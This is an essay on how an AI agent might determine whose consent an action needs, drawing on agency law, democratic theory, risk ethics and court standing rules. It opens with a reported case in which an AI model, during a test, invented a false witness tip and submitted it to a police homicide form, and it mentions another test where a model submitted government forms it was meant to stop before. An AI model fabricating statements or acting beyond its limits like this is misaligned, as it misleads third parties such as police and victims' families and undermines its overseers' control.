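# How an AI Agent Should Decide Whose Consent an Action Needs

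## What does it mean for an action to need someone's consent?

An action needs a person's consent when doing it without their agreement would wrong them. People may also have weaker claims, such as a claim to be told beforehand or to give their view. These questions arise for an AI agent, a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation. It sends messages, fills in forms, places orders and changes settings, often through many steps that nobody approves individually. Whoever gives the instructions has agreed, at least roughly, to what the agent does, but its actions also affect people who have agreed to nothing. Philosophers, judges, planning authorities and research ethics committees worked on versions of this problem long before AI agents existed, because employees, builders and scientists also affect people who never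 hired them.

A false police tip submitted in the summer of 2026 illustrates most of what it means for an action to need someone's consent. Late on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips on open homicide cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was running a test in which it had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One of those pages was about a real killing. The model wrote that it might have information, added "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named a street it had taken from the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic's account, reports that there was no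 witness and that the page included no description to match. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or sign in to an account, type in personal details or make a "destructive" submission, but it had not ruled out filling in forms. The police had opened the form to the public only to hear from people who know something about a killing. Nobody at the department had agreed to receive test data through it. The tip could also have affected detectives who might have spent days on it, the victim's relatives, and anyone on that street who looked like a suspect.

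The tip went to spam, and no investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after it was made, and the police learned of it on October 7, after 81 days (Anthropic's own account puts the disclosure a day later). The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases of this type under sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. That seems a fair description of the outcome, but the department had no chance to limit the damage itself because it didn't know about the tip for almost three months.

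### Principals and third parties

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent is meant to follow. A third party is anyone an action affects who is not a principal. In Philadelphia, Anthropic was the principal, and the police department and the victim's family were third parties.

The terms "principal" and "third party" come from the law of agency, the body of rules about people who act for others. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes an Australian judgment of 1958 that describes agency as "an authority or capacity in one person to create legal relations" between a principal and third parties. Lawyers therefore count the agent, the principal and the third party. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that the concept of an agent computer scientists have tended to use has room for only two parties, the agent and the programmer or user who supplies its objective.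 Under that concept, a third party such as a police department is part of the environment, like the layout of a web page.

Agency law still uses "third party" more narrowly than it is meant here. The term mostly refers to someone who deals with the agent, such as a seller who wants to know whether the principal will honor an order. Under the rule of ostensible authority, the order binds the principal if the principal's words or conduct led the seller to reasonably believe that the agent had authority, even if the principal never granted it. *AI Agents and the Law* argues that without such rules, principals could keep the gains from their agents' dealings and disown the harms, so people would stop dealing with agents and most commerce through them would vanish. These rules protect people who chose to do business with an agent, but they do much less for someone who never dealt with the agent,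 such as a person who comes home to find a hole in the wall.

A principal's permission cannot replace another person's consent, because a principal can pass on only the permissions that the principal has. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes delegation as changing how a user's entitlement is exercised but not who holds it, so the agent stays under the limits that would bind the user. The paper uses this point to argue that websites should not shut out an agent where they would admit its user, but the same reasoning also restricts agents. A man who may not walk into his neighbour's garden cannot authorise an agent to send a contractor there. A woman who lets an agent read her letters gives up only her own grounds for complaint, so a friend who wrote to her in confidence can still object.

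Recent work on agents and privacy has reached this conclusion too. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) states that a principal cannot consent for the colleagues, family members, visitors or bystanders who appear in the same channels. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives an office example involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that people connect to their own email, calendar and chat accounts. When one employee gives it access to a shared Slack workspace, the agent can combine the messages, schedules and working relationships of everyone else there without exceeding that employee's formal permissions. The colleagues may not know the agent is there. The paper uses the term "asymmetric consent" for this situation, in which one person turns on a system that affects many others.

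An agent inherits its principal's freedom to act in ways that affect other people, and it has to ask for their consent where the principal would have had to. If a shopkeeper tells an agent to cut prices and a rival loses customers, nobody thinks the agent should have asked the rival. The price cut is permissible because the shopkeeper was already free to make it, not because the shopkeeper gave the instruction.

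So whether a principal authorised an action and whether a third party had to agree to it are separate questions, and an agent can get either one wrong. Fortune mentions another Anthropic test, in which a model overstepped its instructions by submitting forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submission. The model in the Philadelphia case arguably did not overstep its instructions, unless a false murder tip counts as "destructive". But even if Anthropic had expressly allowed form submissions, the tip would have wronged the police just as much. Nor does a third party's consent replace the principal's authorisation. A neighbour who says "go ahead and drill" has not approved anyone's budget for the drilling.

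### What makes consent valid

Consent is informed and voluntary agreement that makes an action permissible when it would otherwise wrong the person agreeing. For example, a patient's consent distinguishes surgery from assault, and an owner's consent distinguishes borrowing from theft. An action that would wrong nobody needs no consent, so a pedestrian does not need everyone else's agreement to walk on the pavement.

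Consent counts only if the person knows what they are agreeing to, including anything likely to change their mind. This is hard even for human researchers. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) interviewed practitioners who involve the public in building AI systems. These practitioners were working to produce consent documents that people could read, but they reported that participants were still nervous because nobody could tell them how the systems would turn out. An agent may also have to describe steps it has not chosen yet. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that one high-level task can set off a cascade of smaller actions, with retries and fallbacks, across several services and other agents. A user who asks for a restaurant reservation may not expect their address to go to a booking provider, let alone to a second one if the first fails.

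Consent must also be voluntary. It is not voluntary if the person is threatened, or if refusing would mean losing something they cannot reasonably give up. Ordinary persuasion does not make consent involuntary, but the line between persuasion and coercion is blurry. Agents can keep pressing in ways that people rarely do, because they do not tire. If an agent repeats a request every hour until the person agrees, it probably has not obtained consent.

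Consent also requires capacity, the ability to understand a decision and weigh it. Capacity depends on the decision as well as the person. A ten-year-old, for example, can agree to lend a bicycle but not to have an operation. Infants, unconscious patients and people with advanced dementia may be unable to consent to much at all, in which case a proxy has to decide for them.

Finally, the person needs a chance to withdraw. The practitioners in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* reminded participants that they could leave at any time, and some confirmed the agreement again after they had worked together. With agents, withdrawal can fail for purely technical reasons. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that if a user revokes consent halfway through a delegated task, another agent further down the line may carry on, and the recipients of the user's data may already have stored it. The effect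 of withdrawal also depends on the action. It can stop a recording partway through but does little once a hole has been drilled. Before it asks for consent, an agent should therefore know how it would stop and what it could undo.

An unanswered message satisfies none of these conditions. The sender cannot tell whether the other person understood it or even opened it. If an agent writes to fifty people and twelve reply, the other thirty-eight have not consented.

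### Five degrees of say

A person affected by an action may have a claim to a say in it that falls short of a veto. It helps to distinguish five degrees of say, from strongest to weakest.

| Degree of say | What the agent has to do | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse | Ask, and wait for the answer | Make the action impermissible by saying no |
| Consultation | Ask for a view while the plan can still change, and consider it | Persuade, without binding anyone |
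| Notice beforehand | Tell the person in time to prepare | Take precautions, or object through some other channel |
| Notice afterwards, with a way to challenge | Tell the person what happened, who is responsible and where to contest it | Seek a correction, a reversal or compensation |
| None | Nothing towards that person in particular | Use whatever general remedies the law provides |

"Standing" here means a recognised claim to be heard or to refuse, so it covers the top two rows. Courts use "legal standing" more narrowly, to mean the right to bring a case.

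Consultation is the easiest of these to fake. An agent consults people only if a good enough reason from them could still change its plan. If it has already placed the order when it asks for comments, it has only notified them, even if the email is labeled a consultation.

The Philadelphia police eventually got notice afterwards, but a challenge is much less useful after 81 days than after one. A challenge also requires a record that connects the complaint to the act. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it studied, and found that the people affected rarely got notice, standing, an identifier for the action or any way to challenge it. The paper adds that a system can offer its user controls during a task and a complaints channel after deployment without linking the two to the same action. A murder victim's relative who wanted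 to complain about a false tip would first have to learn that the tip existed, that a machine wrote it, and whose machine it was.

The order of the rows is only approximate, since a quick and complete reversal of the action may be better for someone than a consultation that nobody takes seriously. A person with no say has no claim to hear from the agent about this particular action, but they still count morally. The agent should not harm them carelessly, and a decent principal will take their interests into account.

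Listing everyone an action affects is a sensible place for an agent to start, and the police department would have been on that list. But the list doesn't tell the agent what it owes each party, so asking everyone on it doesn't settle whose consent the action needs. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* leans toward this list-and-ask approach when it calls for consent and governance that reflect collective impact.

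The size of an action's effect doesn't settle whether it needs consent either. A new supermarket can ruin the grocer across the road, but its owners don't need the grocer's permission. A stranger who borrows a coat from a café hook for ten minutes should have asked, even if he brings it back dry and does almost no harm. An honest witness who submits a true tip through the same form as the false one sends detectives to someone's door, reopens the case for the family and may put a person in prison. The witness needs nobody's consent, although these effects are far larger than anything Claude caused and fall on the same people.

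One person can also be entitled to different degrees of say over different parts of a job. A landlord renovating a building may owe a tenant a warning about noise in the stairwell, but a chance to refuse before workmen enter the bedroom. How much say a person has therefore depends on which effect is in question, and an agent that assigns each person one label for the whole job will get some of them wrong.

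An agent can fail to seek consent that an action needs (a missed request) or seek consent that the action does not need (a needless request). Current agents mostly ask the user who instructed them, so they can easily miss other people whose consent is needed. Asking everyone whose consent might be needed would produce many needless requests, and if the agent treated every answer as binding, one objector could stop almost any action. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* leaves for future work the question of whose consent governs an effect on bystanders who never interacted with the agent.

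### The intercom

Suppose the manager of a housing cooperative, a building that its residents own jointly and run through an elected board, tells an AI agent to replace the door intercom with a face-recognition camera by Monday. The agent has to choose and order a camera, drop the current supplier, book an installer and get the residents' faces on file. The camera turns each resident's face into a numerical template and compares the stored templates with the face of anyone who comes to the door. It has to scan strangers too, to determine that they don't match a resident.

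The manager who gave the instruction works for the board, and the agent does not know whether the board has approved the change or heard of it. The manager and the board both act for the cooperative, which is the agent's principal. If the manager exceeded their authority, the cooperative may still have to pay for the camera, because the seller could argue that the cooperative let the manager appear to have that authority (ostensible authority).

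Sixty residents live in the building. The adult members own the cooperative, so the principal acts for them as a group, but each of them will also pass the camera every time they come home. Some residents are children, who have no vote in the cooperative, and the youngest could not understand what a face template is. The agent can write to all the residents within a second, but they will need some days to read the message, discuss it and reply, and they may not finish before Monday.

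Visitors and couriers are harder to reach because nobody can list them in advance. A visitor may come only once in ten years, while a courier may have to come every morning for work. For most of them, it isn't practical to tell them anything until they are at the door, and by then the camera may already have scanned them.

To mount the equipment, the installer has to drill into the wall of the adjoining house. The neighbour who owns it is one identifiable person with a known address, who does not belong to the cooperative and may never use its door. The supplier of the current intercom is just as easy to find. It will lose the contract and its income to a competitor, but nobody will drill into its premises, and the new camera will scan its staff only if they visit.

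## When does an effect on a person give that person a right to refuse?

The simplest answer would be that any serious enough effect gives a person a right to refuse. People resent it when someone else settles a matter that changes their lives, and political philosophers have built on that resentment the all-affected principle, according to which everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in making it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, mention a forerunner in the Roman law code of Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". They also quote the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion that anyone would find. The Roman wording comes close to giving each person a veto, but modern defenders mostly mean a vote or some other share of influence.

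### The all-affected principle

The case for the principle rests on self-government. People do not govern their own lives if they have to live with the results of decisions that others make, whether those others are monarchs, foreign legislators or company directors. Fung and Gray illustrate this with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a Texan billionaire fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some regions a milder climate and others worse storms. The people in the stormy regions have no vote in Texas and no other peaceful way to influence the project, and one country eventually sends soldiers. The people in these regions seem to have had a claim to be asked about the project.

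Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, criticises the principle but first puts it in its most defensible form. In this form, competent adults should have an equal right to take part in a decision if, and only if, it is likely to affect their interests significantly. Only harms count, and distaste for how the neighbours live is not enough to be a harm. This version avoids the easy objections that the principle would give people a vote over trivial effects or someone else's private habits.

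The harder objection concerns what "affect" means. Robert Goodin, who supports the principle, argued in 2007 that it takes in almost everyone if applied consistently. Lagerspetz reconstructs the argument with a choice between approving a project and doing nothing, where one option would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If the right to take part belongs to those whom the decision actually affects, then either A or B alone has it, depending on which option is chosen. Nobody could know who was entitled to decide until the decision had been made, and both obviously had something at stake.

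So the principle has to cover everyone whom any option could affect. But there are always more options, because a dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could have gone to another, and anyone who would have gained from that other purpose has a possible interest in the choice. Goodin therefore accepted that in principle "virtually everyone" should have a vote on "virtually everything". He admitted that this might be wildly impractical and suggested looking for arrangements that come as close to it as possible.

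An agent replacing a cooperative's intercom would face the same difficulty. A face-recognition camera would scan everyone who comes to the door. A keypad would scan nobody but might shut out a resident who cannot see the keys. The cooperative could also spend the money on the roof or give it away, which would affect other people. An agent that tried to list everyone it might affect before choosing a plan would never finish.

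Lagerspetz thinks Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, and he counts this against the principle. Theorists had hoped the principle would solve the boundary problem, the question of who should take part in a democratic decision. A vote can't settle that question, because someone would first have to decide who may vote on it. But if the principle includes all of humanity, any workable boundary has to be based on something other than facts about who is affected. Choosing the group that comes closest to all of humanity doesn't help much either. If it is impractical for all of humanity to decide a local matter, it doesn't follow that the nation should decide it rather than the village, since the reasons against the larger group may also apply to the nation.

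Goodin saw no harm in including too many people. Suppose a decision affects a thousand people, and a million others with nothing at stake also vote. He argued that if the million vote at random, about half will go each way, so their votes will cancel and the thousand will decide. But random votes cancel only approximately. When a million people vote by tossing a coin, a lead of a thousand votes for one side is ordinary, and that is as many votes as the affected group has in total. If the affected group splits 600 to 400, the random votes will overturn its decision about 42 percent of the time. Lagerspetz points out that people with nothing at stake do not vote at random. They vote from prejudice or a wish to control how others live, so the thousand govern themselves only as long as the million let them.

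Another way to defend the principle is to narrow the effects that count. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, limits them to effects on people's essential interests in developing themselves and directing their own lives. That would considerably reduce the number of people who count as affected, and it seems a good guide to whose situation deserves attention. But an agent still can't use it to determine who may refuse, because some decisions affect central parts of a person's life without giving that person any say.

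### Authority and entitlement

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, under which the people who have to obey a government's decisions should have a part in making them. Lagerspetz cites Olympe de Gouges, who insisted during the French Revolution that women who could go to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature. The all-subjected principle has a practical advantage, since we can know who is entitled to take part before anyone makes a decision.

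However, the all-subjected principle covers only people who are under someone's authority. Residents of a housing cooperative have to follow its rules, which is a good reason for them to have votes in it. The neighbour whose wall the installer wants to drill does not have to obey anyone in the building, so under this principle the neighbour would have no say, and that can't be right. The principle may well explain who should vote on common rules, but it was never meant to explain what one private party may do to another.

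In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered this question in terms of people's rights against each other. In his example, four men propose marriage to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, as well as anyone else who hoped to marry one of them, but nobody would suggest that she and the four men vote on it. The rejected suitors have no right to a say in her decision, even though they lose more than most objectors in a planning dispute.

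Nozick adds other cases with the same structure. The musicians of the Symphony of the Air depended on their conductor, Arturo Toscanini, for their income, but they had no right to a say in whether he retired. Someone who lends a group a bus for a year may take it back at the end of the year, even if the borrowers have arranged their lives around it. In Nozick's view, whether people have a right to a say depends on how an action affects them. Killing someone or cutting off their arm violates their rights, but people have a right to turn down a proposal or retire from a job, however much it hurts others.

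Nozick's example of the suitors refutes the idea that a big enough effect on someone gives them a veto. Nozick also doubts that there are any decisions in which people could claim a say merely because of the effect on them. This is less convincing, because Toscanini's musicians could accept that he was free to retire and still think he owed them a few months' warning. In a parenthesis, Nozick leaves room for the view that people should take others into account when they make decisions that are theirs to make.

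Lagerspetz keeps a weaker form of the all-affected principle that fits these cases better. He argues that in most contexts, a significant effect on someone's life gives that person a prima facie right to be heard, which holds unless something outweighs it. This may be a right to information, to consultation, or to complain or appeal. Fung and Gray also list forms of influence short of a vote, such as the right to speak at a council meeting, or a duty on decision makers to review how their decisions affect other people. An effect on a person can justify the middle rows of the earlier table, consultation and notice, without justifying the top row.

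### Steel on the pedestrian and the downstairs neighbour

In *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, Steel (2026), a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, argues that people do not, as a general rule, have a right to refuse to let someone else put their lives at risk. He is asking whether researchers need a community's permission before they run a study there, but his argument also answers a defence of vetoes based on physical danger. A defender might turn to that defence after conceding that the suitors had no veto because they lost only an opportunity.

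He begins with people who live near a study but don't take part in it, and who might, for example, catch a disease from a participant. Each competent participant decides individually, may refuse even minor burdens, and may withdraw at any time without penalty, regardless of the effect on the study. If everyone nearby had the same rights, any one of them could stop the research. Almost every trial burdens someone outside it, even if only by making it harder to park, so almost no trial could go ahead.

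This result would be very inconvenient, but a right can exist even if it is inconvenient. Steel therefore uses everyday examples to argue against the starting principle, that nobody may impose a risk or burden on a person who has not agreed to it. Someone who moves into an empty flat imposes noise on the people below, and a driver imposes a tiny risk of death on every pedestrian the car passes. Neither has to ask first, and it seems desirable that they don't have to.

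His main argument combines these two cases. Suppose that going out for a drive slightly raises a pedestrian's risk of death, while staying at home slightly raises the risk that the floor will collapse and kill the downstairs neighbour. The driver has to do one or the other. If both people had a right to veto the option that endangers them, both could refuse, and the driver would have no permissible option. So they cannot both have that right.

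The example is contrived, but the problem is general. Vetoes are consistent with each other only if some permissible option remains when everyone uses them. A veto over danger fails this test whenever every option endangers somebody. Exempting inaction, so that people may veto what others do but never what they leave undone, would not help in Steel's case, because staying at home is both the inactive option and the one that might kill the neighbour. The exemption would also be awkward for an agent, because leaving the old intercom in place also puts the residents at risk if it no longer locks properly.

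### Moving the veto to the community

A natural reply is that the community should hold the veto. A town can set speed limits and standards for floors, even though no single pedestrian can forbid driving. Steel quotes a defence of community vetoes over field trials of genetically modified animals, which holds that communities should decide what happens in their own backyards and playgrounds.

Steel agrees that communities have this authority but denies that researchers must seek their permission separately. He argues that in a democratic state, people already exercise this authority through the governments they elect and the laws those governments pass, so a researcher who obeys the law has the community's permission. Requiring direct consultation for every decision would imply that only direct democracies are legitimate. Further consultation can improve the quality of the permission, and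 it is most useful where democratic institutions work badly.

A community veto also requires deciding which community holds it. Steel discusses a French trial in gay men of DoxyPEP, an antibiotic treatment to prevent certain sexually transmitted infections. The participants consented, but the trial could also affect other gay men through infection rates, antibiotic resistance and changing expectations about condoms. Those effects might be a reason for gay men in France to decide as a group, but they are an equally good reason for French society as a whole to decide, since resistant bacteria spread beyond gay men. Goodin found much the same expansion, though Steel stops it at the democratic state, which he considers the best available way to combine everyone's interests.

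Democratic states often neglect minorities and have sometimes approved abusive research on them. Steel accepts that a state can fail a group so badly that it cannot give permission on the group's behalf. But he wants to keep this exception narrow, because every state has marginalised groups. If that were enough to cancel a state's authority over research, it would also cancel its authority over zoning, fire safety and taxes.

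He compares groups that fall within the exception to a patient who has lost the capacity to decide and has nobody to speak for them. Doctors should wait if the patient may soon recover and the decision depends heavily on personal values. They should go ahead if waiting is dangerous and almost anyone would accept the treatment. By this reasoning, researchers could test roof coatings that keep houses cool in a place where no legitimate body could give permission, since hardly anyone objects to relief from dangerous heat. A study on a deeply controversial social issue might have to wait, even though no legitimate body is available to give permission.

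Steel sees value in consultation. In the early 2000s, the authorities in Cambodia and Cameroon cancelled trials of a drug to prevent HIV after public controversies. The researchers in Cambodia had held many public meetings, but people who attended felt stonewalled. Later trials found the approach highly effective, so the delay probably did great harm. Better consultation might have saved the trials, and it could also have given the women concerned more control over their lives. Researchers may weigh these benefits against cost and delay, but they may not trade away a participant's informed consent. Respect also limits how much delay is reasonable, since it includes concern for people's health. For example, a doctor could respectfully wait a while for a patient to wake up and decide about a suspicious lump, but not until the patient died of it.

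The argument about the pedestrian and the neighbour seems sound, but the reply to the community veto applies less easily to AI agents. Medical research is heavily regulated, so a study that follows the rules has met standards that legislators and officials deliberately set. An agent can do in seconds things that used to take so much effort that nobody bothered to regulate them. In those areas, the lack of a prohibition is weak evidence that the community accepts the activity. Public permission also doesn't replace the consent of individuals who have a right to refuse. Even if a city allows cameras above front doors, a resident who wants to drill into a neighbour's wall to install one still needs the neighbour's consent.

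### The arithmetic of unanimity

Even where individual vetoes would not contradict each other, they quickly become hard to satisfy. If an action needs the agreement of *n* people, and each agrees independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them agree is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. For the sixty people in the building, with a probability of 0.98 each, this gives

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30.

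If a proposal needs the consent of 60 people, and each independently agrees with a probability of 0.98, it would fail about 70 percent of the time even though nearly everyone likes it. If the individual probability is 0.95, the chance of unanimity drops below 5 percent. For a 90 percent chance of unanimity, each person would need to agree with a probability of about 0.998. With 600 people and a probability of 0.98, the chance of unanimity is about five in a million.

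Neighbours talk to each other, so their answers will not be independent. If they tend to agree, the chance that all sixty consent rises, and it would reach 98 percent if they always gave the same answer. Vetoes can also make refusal more likely, because a person who knows that one refusal will block the project may refuse in order to get a better deal.

None of this refutes anyone's right to refuse. If sixty patients each need an operation, each can refuse their own without trouble, because one refusal cancels only one operation. Requiring everyone's consent becomes a problem when a single action affects everybody and can't be divided. An agent can sometimes divide an action that looked indivisible. For example, it could store face templates only for the residents who agree, and give the others a key. Making a camera ignore particular people as they walk past would be much harder.

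### Where a right to refuse comes from

If an effect on a person is not enough to give them a right to refuse, that right most plausibly comes from a claim they already have over their body, their property, their private information, or a promise someone has made to them. An action needs a person's consent when it would interfere with one of these.

People have a right to refuse effects on their own body or property, so the surgeon must ask the patient before operating, and the installer must ask the neighbour before drilling even a small hole in the neighbour's wall. Private information is similar, so a friend who wrote in confidence can object when an agent reads the letter. Promises are slightly different because they give people control over things they would otherwise have no say in. The intercom supplier has no general claim to keep the cooperative as a customer, but if the cooperative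 promised to stay for two years, it needs the supplier's agreement to leave early.

This account gives the right answer in Nozick's cases. The suitors had no claim over the woman's future, and the borrowers' claim to the bus ran out at the end of the year. It also mostly avoids Steel's contradiction. A person can respect everyone's body, walls and letters at once by leaving them alone, whereas nobody can avoid every risk to everyone. Promises are the exception, since someone can promise the same evening to two friends, but that person created the conflict by making both promises.

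Some boundaries are less clear. Noise and smells often cross property lines, and most people think this is permissible only in some cases. A photograph taken in the street may or may not intrude on the privacy of the people in it. It may also matter whether an action uses a person or harms them only as a side effect. The idea of a boundary does not show exactly where each one lies, so an agent will have to rely on law and custom, which settle many of these cases.

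A person who has a claim does not always have a veto. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) separate two decisions that every legal system has to make. The first is whose interest prevails when interests conflict. If Taney likes noise and his neighbor Marshall likes silence, the law must entitle one of them to have his way. The second is how to protect that entitlement, and they describe three ways to do so.

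Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. The holder can refuse any offer, so this is a full right to refuse. Under a liability rule, someone else may take or destroy the entitlement if they pay the value that a public body such as a court determines, even if the holder insists on a higher price. If an entitlement is inalienable, its transfer is not permitted even when the holder and a buyer both consent.

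The same possession can fall under all three kinds of protection. Marshall needs Taney's agreement to buy Taney's house. The government can take the same house for a public purpose if it pays compensation. And if Taney is drunk or incompetent, he cannot legally sell it. An agent therefore has to know the proposed action and the circumstances before it can tell which kind applies.

Law-and-economics scholars commonly hold that the choice between a veto and compensation depends on practical conditions. As TOTM's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* summarises it for law students, property rules (a veto) suit cases where the value is hard to fix in advance and bargaining is easy. Liability rules (compensation) suit cases where the value is clearer and bargaining is difficult. The neighbour's wall belongs in the first group, since there is only one owner to ask and nobody else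 knows how much she minds. Dust from the drilling that settles on forty parked cars might belong in the second, because a car wash has a known price and finding forty owners takes time. The details are still disputed. *Optional Law in Property* describes scholars who claim that newer types of liability rule work better even where bargaining is easy, and builds on the reply that property law should protect owners with a veto by default.

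Agents could easily misuse the idea of compensation. A liability rule lets someone take a thing without consent only if the law allows it to be taken for compensation and someone other than the taker sets the amount. An agent that has the wall drilled without asking and then sends the neighbour $200 meets neither condition.

### Risk

Drilling into someone's wall certainly interferes with their property. Driving past a pedestrian usually doesn't interfere with them, but it might kill them. Does a person's claim over their own body include a claim against the mere risk of injury?

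The standard theories permit either too little risk or too much. *Does benefit justify research with children?* (Binik 2017) describes this problem, drawing on a 2012 survey by Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff. If people have rights against harm, and consent is what makes a harm permissible, the same rule might apply to risk. Almost nothing would then be permissible, because most actions carry some small chance of serious harm to someone, and each would need the agreement of everyone it endangered. Hayenhjelm and Wolff call this the problem of paralysis. Consequentialism, which judges actions by their total results, permits any risk whose benefits outweigh its harms, so it could let many people's small gains justify a serious danger to a few.

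One compromise is to let people refuse only risks above some threshold, but any particular threshold is hard to justify. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, observes that most people would condemn driving with a one in ten chance of running someone over but would accept a chance of one in a billion. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that the problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless there is an adequate account of the threshold.

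Thresholds are especially unreliable for AI agents, since many copies of an agent can take the same action. Suppose an action has a one in a million chance of seriously injuring someone. A single agent could reasonably ignore that risk. But if agents take the action a million times, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one serious injury is about 63 percent. The risk of each action is still below the threshold, so an agent that considers only its own next step will miss the combined risk.

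Compensation is another possible compromise. Endörfer argues in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that prohibiting highly beneficial activities because they sometimes cause harm would mean giving up a great deal, and that requiring compensation for the harm is likely to be an important part of the alternative. Holm finds practical problems with compensation too, and some losses cannot be repaired. Hayenhjelm's *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to risk even reparable harm on a scale that no one could realistically repair.

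Compensation also depends on finding the victims. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines three chemicals, with a thousand people exposed to each. The first gives five of them a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so those five can prove the chemical caused it. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 percent, and nobody can tell the extra cases from the ten that would have occurred anyway. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 percent, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Each chemical causes about five extra cases, but only the first chemical's victims could bring a claim.

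In 2003, Hansson had offered a different solution to the problem of risk. He argues that people have a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, but that exposing them is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Pedestrians have to accept some danger from cars because the same roads bring them food and ambulances, and many of them endanger other pedestrians when they drive. By contrast, a factory may not spread dangerous fumes over a village that gets nothing from it, even if the total benefit to the country is enormous.

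This approach avoids paralysis, because nobody needs to collect consent from each pedestrian. It also avoids the fault that Hayenhjelm and Wolff find in consequentialism, because the advantage has to reach the person who bears the risk. And it applies to the whole system, so it can account for a million small risks that a threshold for single actions would miss.

The proposal still leaves a lot to judgement. The factory's owner could say that the relevant system is industry as a whole, from which the villagers do benefit. People could also disagree about what to compare the system with. Almost everyone is better off with the present roads than with none, but cyclists might be much better off with different ones. Someone has to decide whether the system is fair, and the people exposed to the risk cannot veto that decision. An AI agent that works for one side is a poor judge of fairness. Steel's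 argument about legitimate law helps here, because traffic rules and safety standards are public decisions about which risks people may impose on each other. An agent that stays within them has a better basis for proceeding than its own opinion about what is fair.

Agents should also be careful about their own estimates of risk. Hansson gives the example of someone who checks a revolver and is sure it is empty. He may be sure enough to put it in a drawer, but he would still reasonably refuse if another person pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger. Similarly, an agent's confidence that no gas pipe runs behind a wall may justify drawing up a plan but not telling the installer to drill.

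### When the existing rights are unjust

One objection to tying vetoes to existing claims is that many of those claims are unjust. People who own a great deal can refuse much more than people who own nothing. Calabresi and Melamed point out that entitlements distribute wealth. Even if everyone starts with the same amount of money, a right to make noise makes the person who likes noise richer than the neighbour who likes silence. Past injustice makes such inequality worse. Where the law gave a husband control over his wife's earnings, an agent that followed legal rights would have asked the husband for permission to spend them, while the all-affected principle would at least have given the wife a say.

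Any rule about who may refuse depends on prior entitlements. In an example from Calabresi and Melamed, Taney wants to make noise and Marshall wants silence. They argue that if society doesn't decide which of them is entitled to what he wants, the stronger one will prevail. The all-affected principle isn't neutral either. Lagerspetz argues that political institutions shape people's interests, so a list of the interests at stake already reflects the arrangements being criticized.

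Which rights people ought to have is a matter for public decision, separate from the question of whose consent an action needs today. An agent that redistributed vetoes according to its own theory of justice would be exercising power over people who had never given it any, which conflicts with the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray suggest using the principle as an early warning that there may be an injustice to investigate when a decision harms someone's important interests and that person has no influence over it. An agent can respond to such a warning by consulting the person and telling its principal about the problem, without inventing a new veto.

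A claim can also exist without legal recognition. The wife had a moral claim to her earnings whatever the law said, just as an enslaved person had a moral claim to their own body. An agent should therefore treat legal rights as a minimum and should not override claims this basic just because the law permits it. Steel concedes a related point, that a state cannot give permission on behalf of a minority it persecutes.

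The reply is less satisfying for ordinary property. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to end the lease of a tenant who has lived in the building for thirty years, and the law allows it. The tenant may have a good argument that housing law should protect such tenants, but many thoughtful people disagree, and the agent has no authority to settle it. The agent can insist on proper notice and pass on what the tenant says, but this is a poor substitute for a right to refuse if the tenant ought to have had one.

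## How do courts decide who may object?

When a person asks a court to stop what someone else is doing, the court checks that the person has legal standing to bring the case before it considers whether the conduct is lawful. Courts have long decided who has standing, so their rules are an obvious model for an agent that must work out whose objections count.

In American federal courts, the rules come from Article III of the Constitution, which limits those courts to deciding "Cases" and "Controversies". In the Supreme Court's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), Justice Brett Kavanaugh summarized the requirement by quoting Justice Antonin Scalia, who said a plaintiff must first answer the question "What's it to you?"

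### Injury, cause and remedy

Justice Scalia wrote the standard version of the test in the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Plaintiffs must prove an injury that is concrete, affects them personally, and has already happened or is imminent. They must also prove that the conduct they complain of caused the injury and that a court's decision is likely to remedy it.

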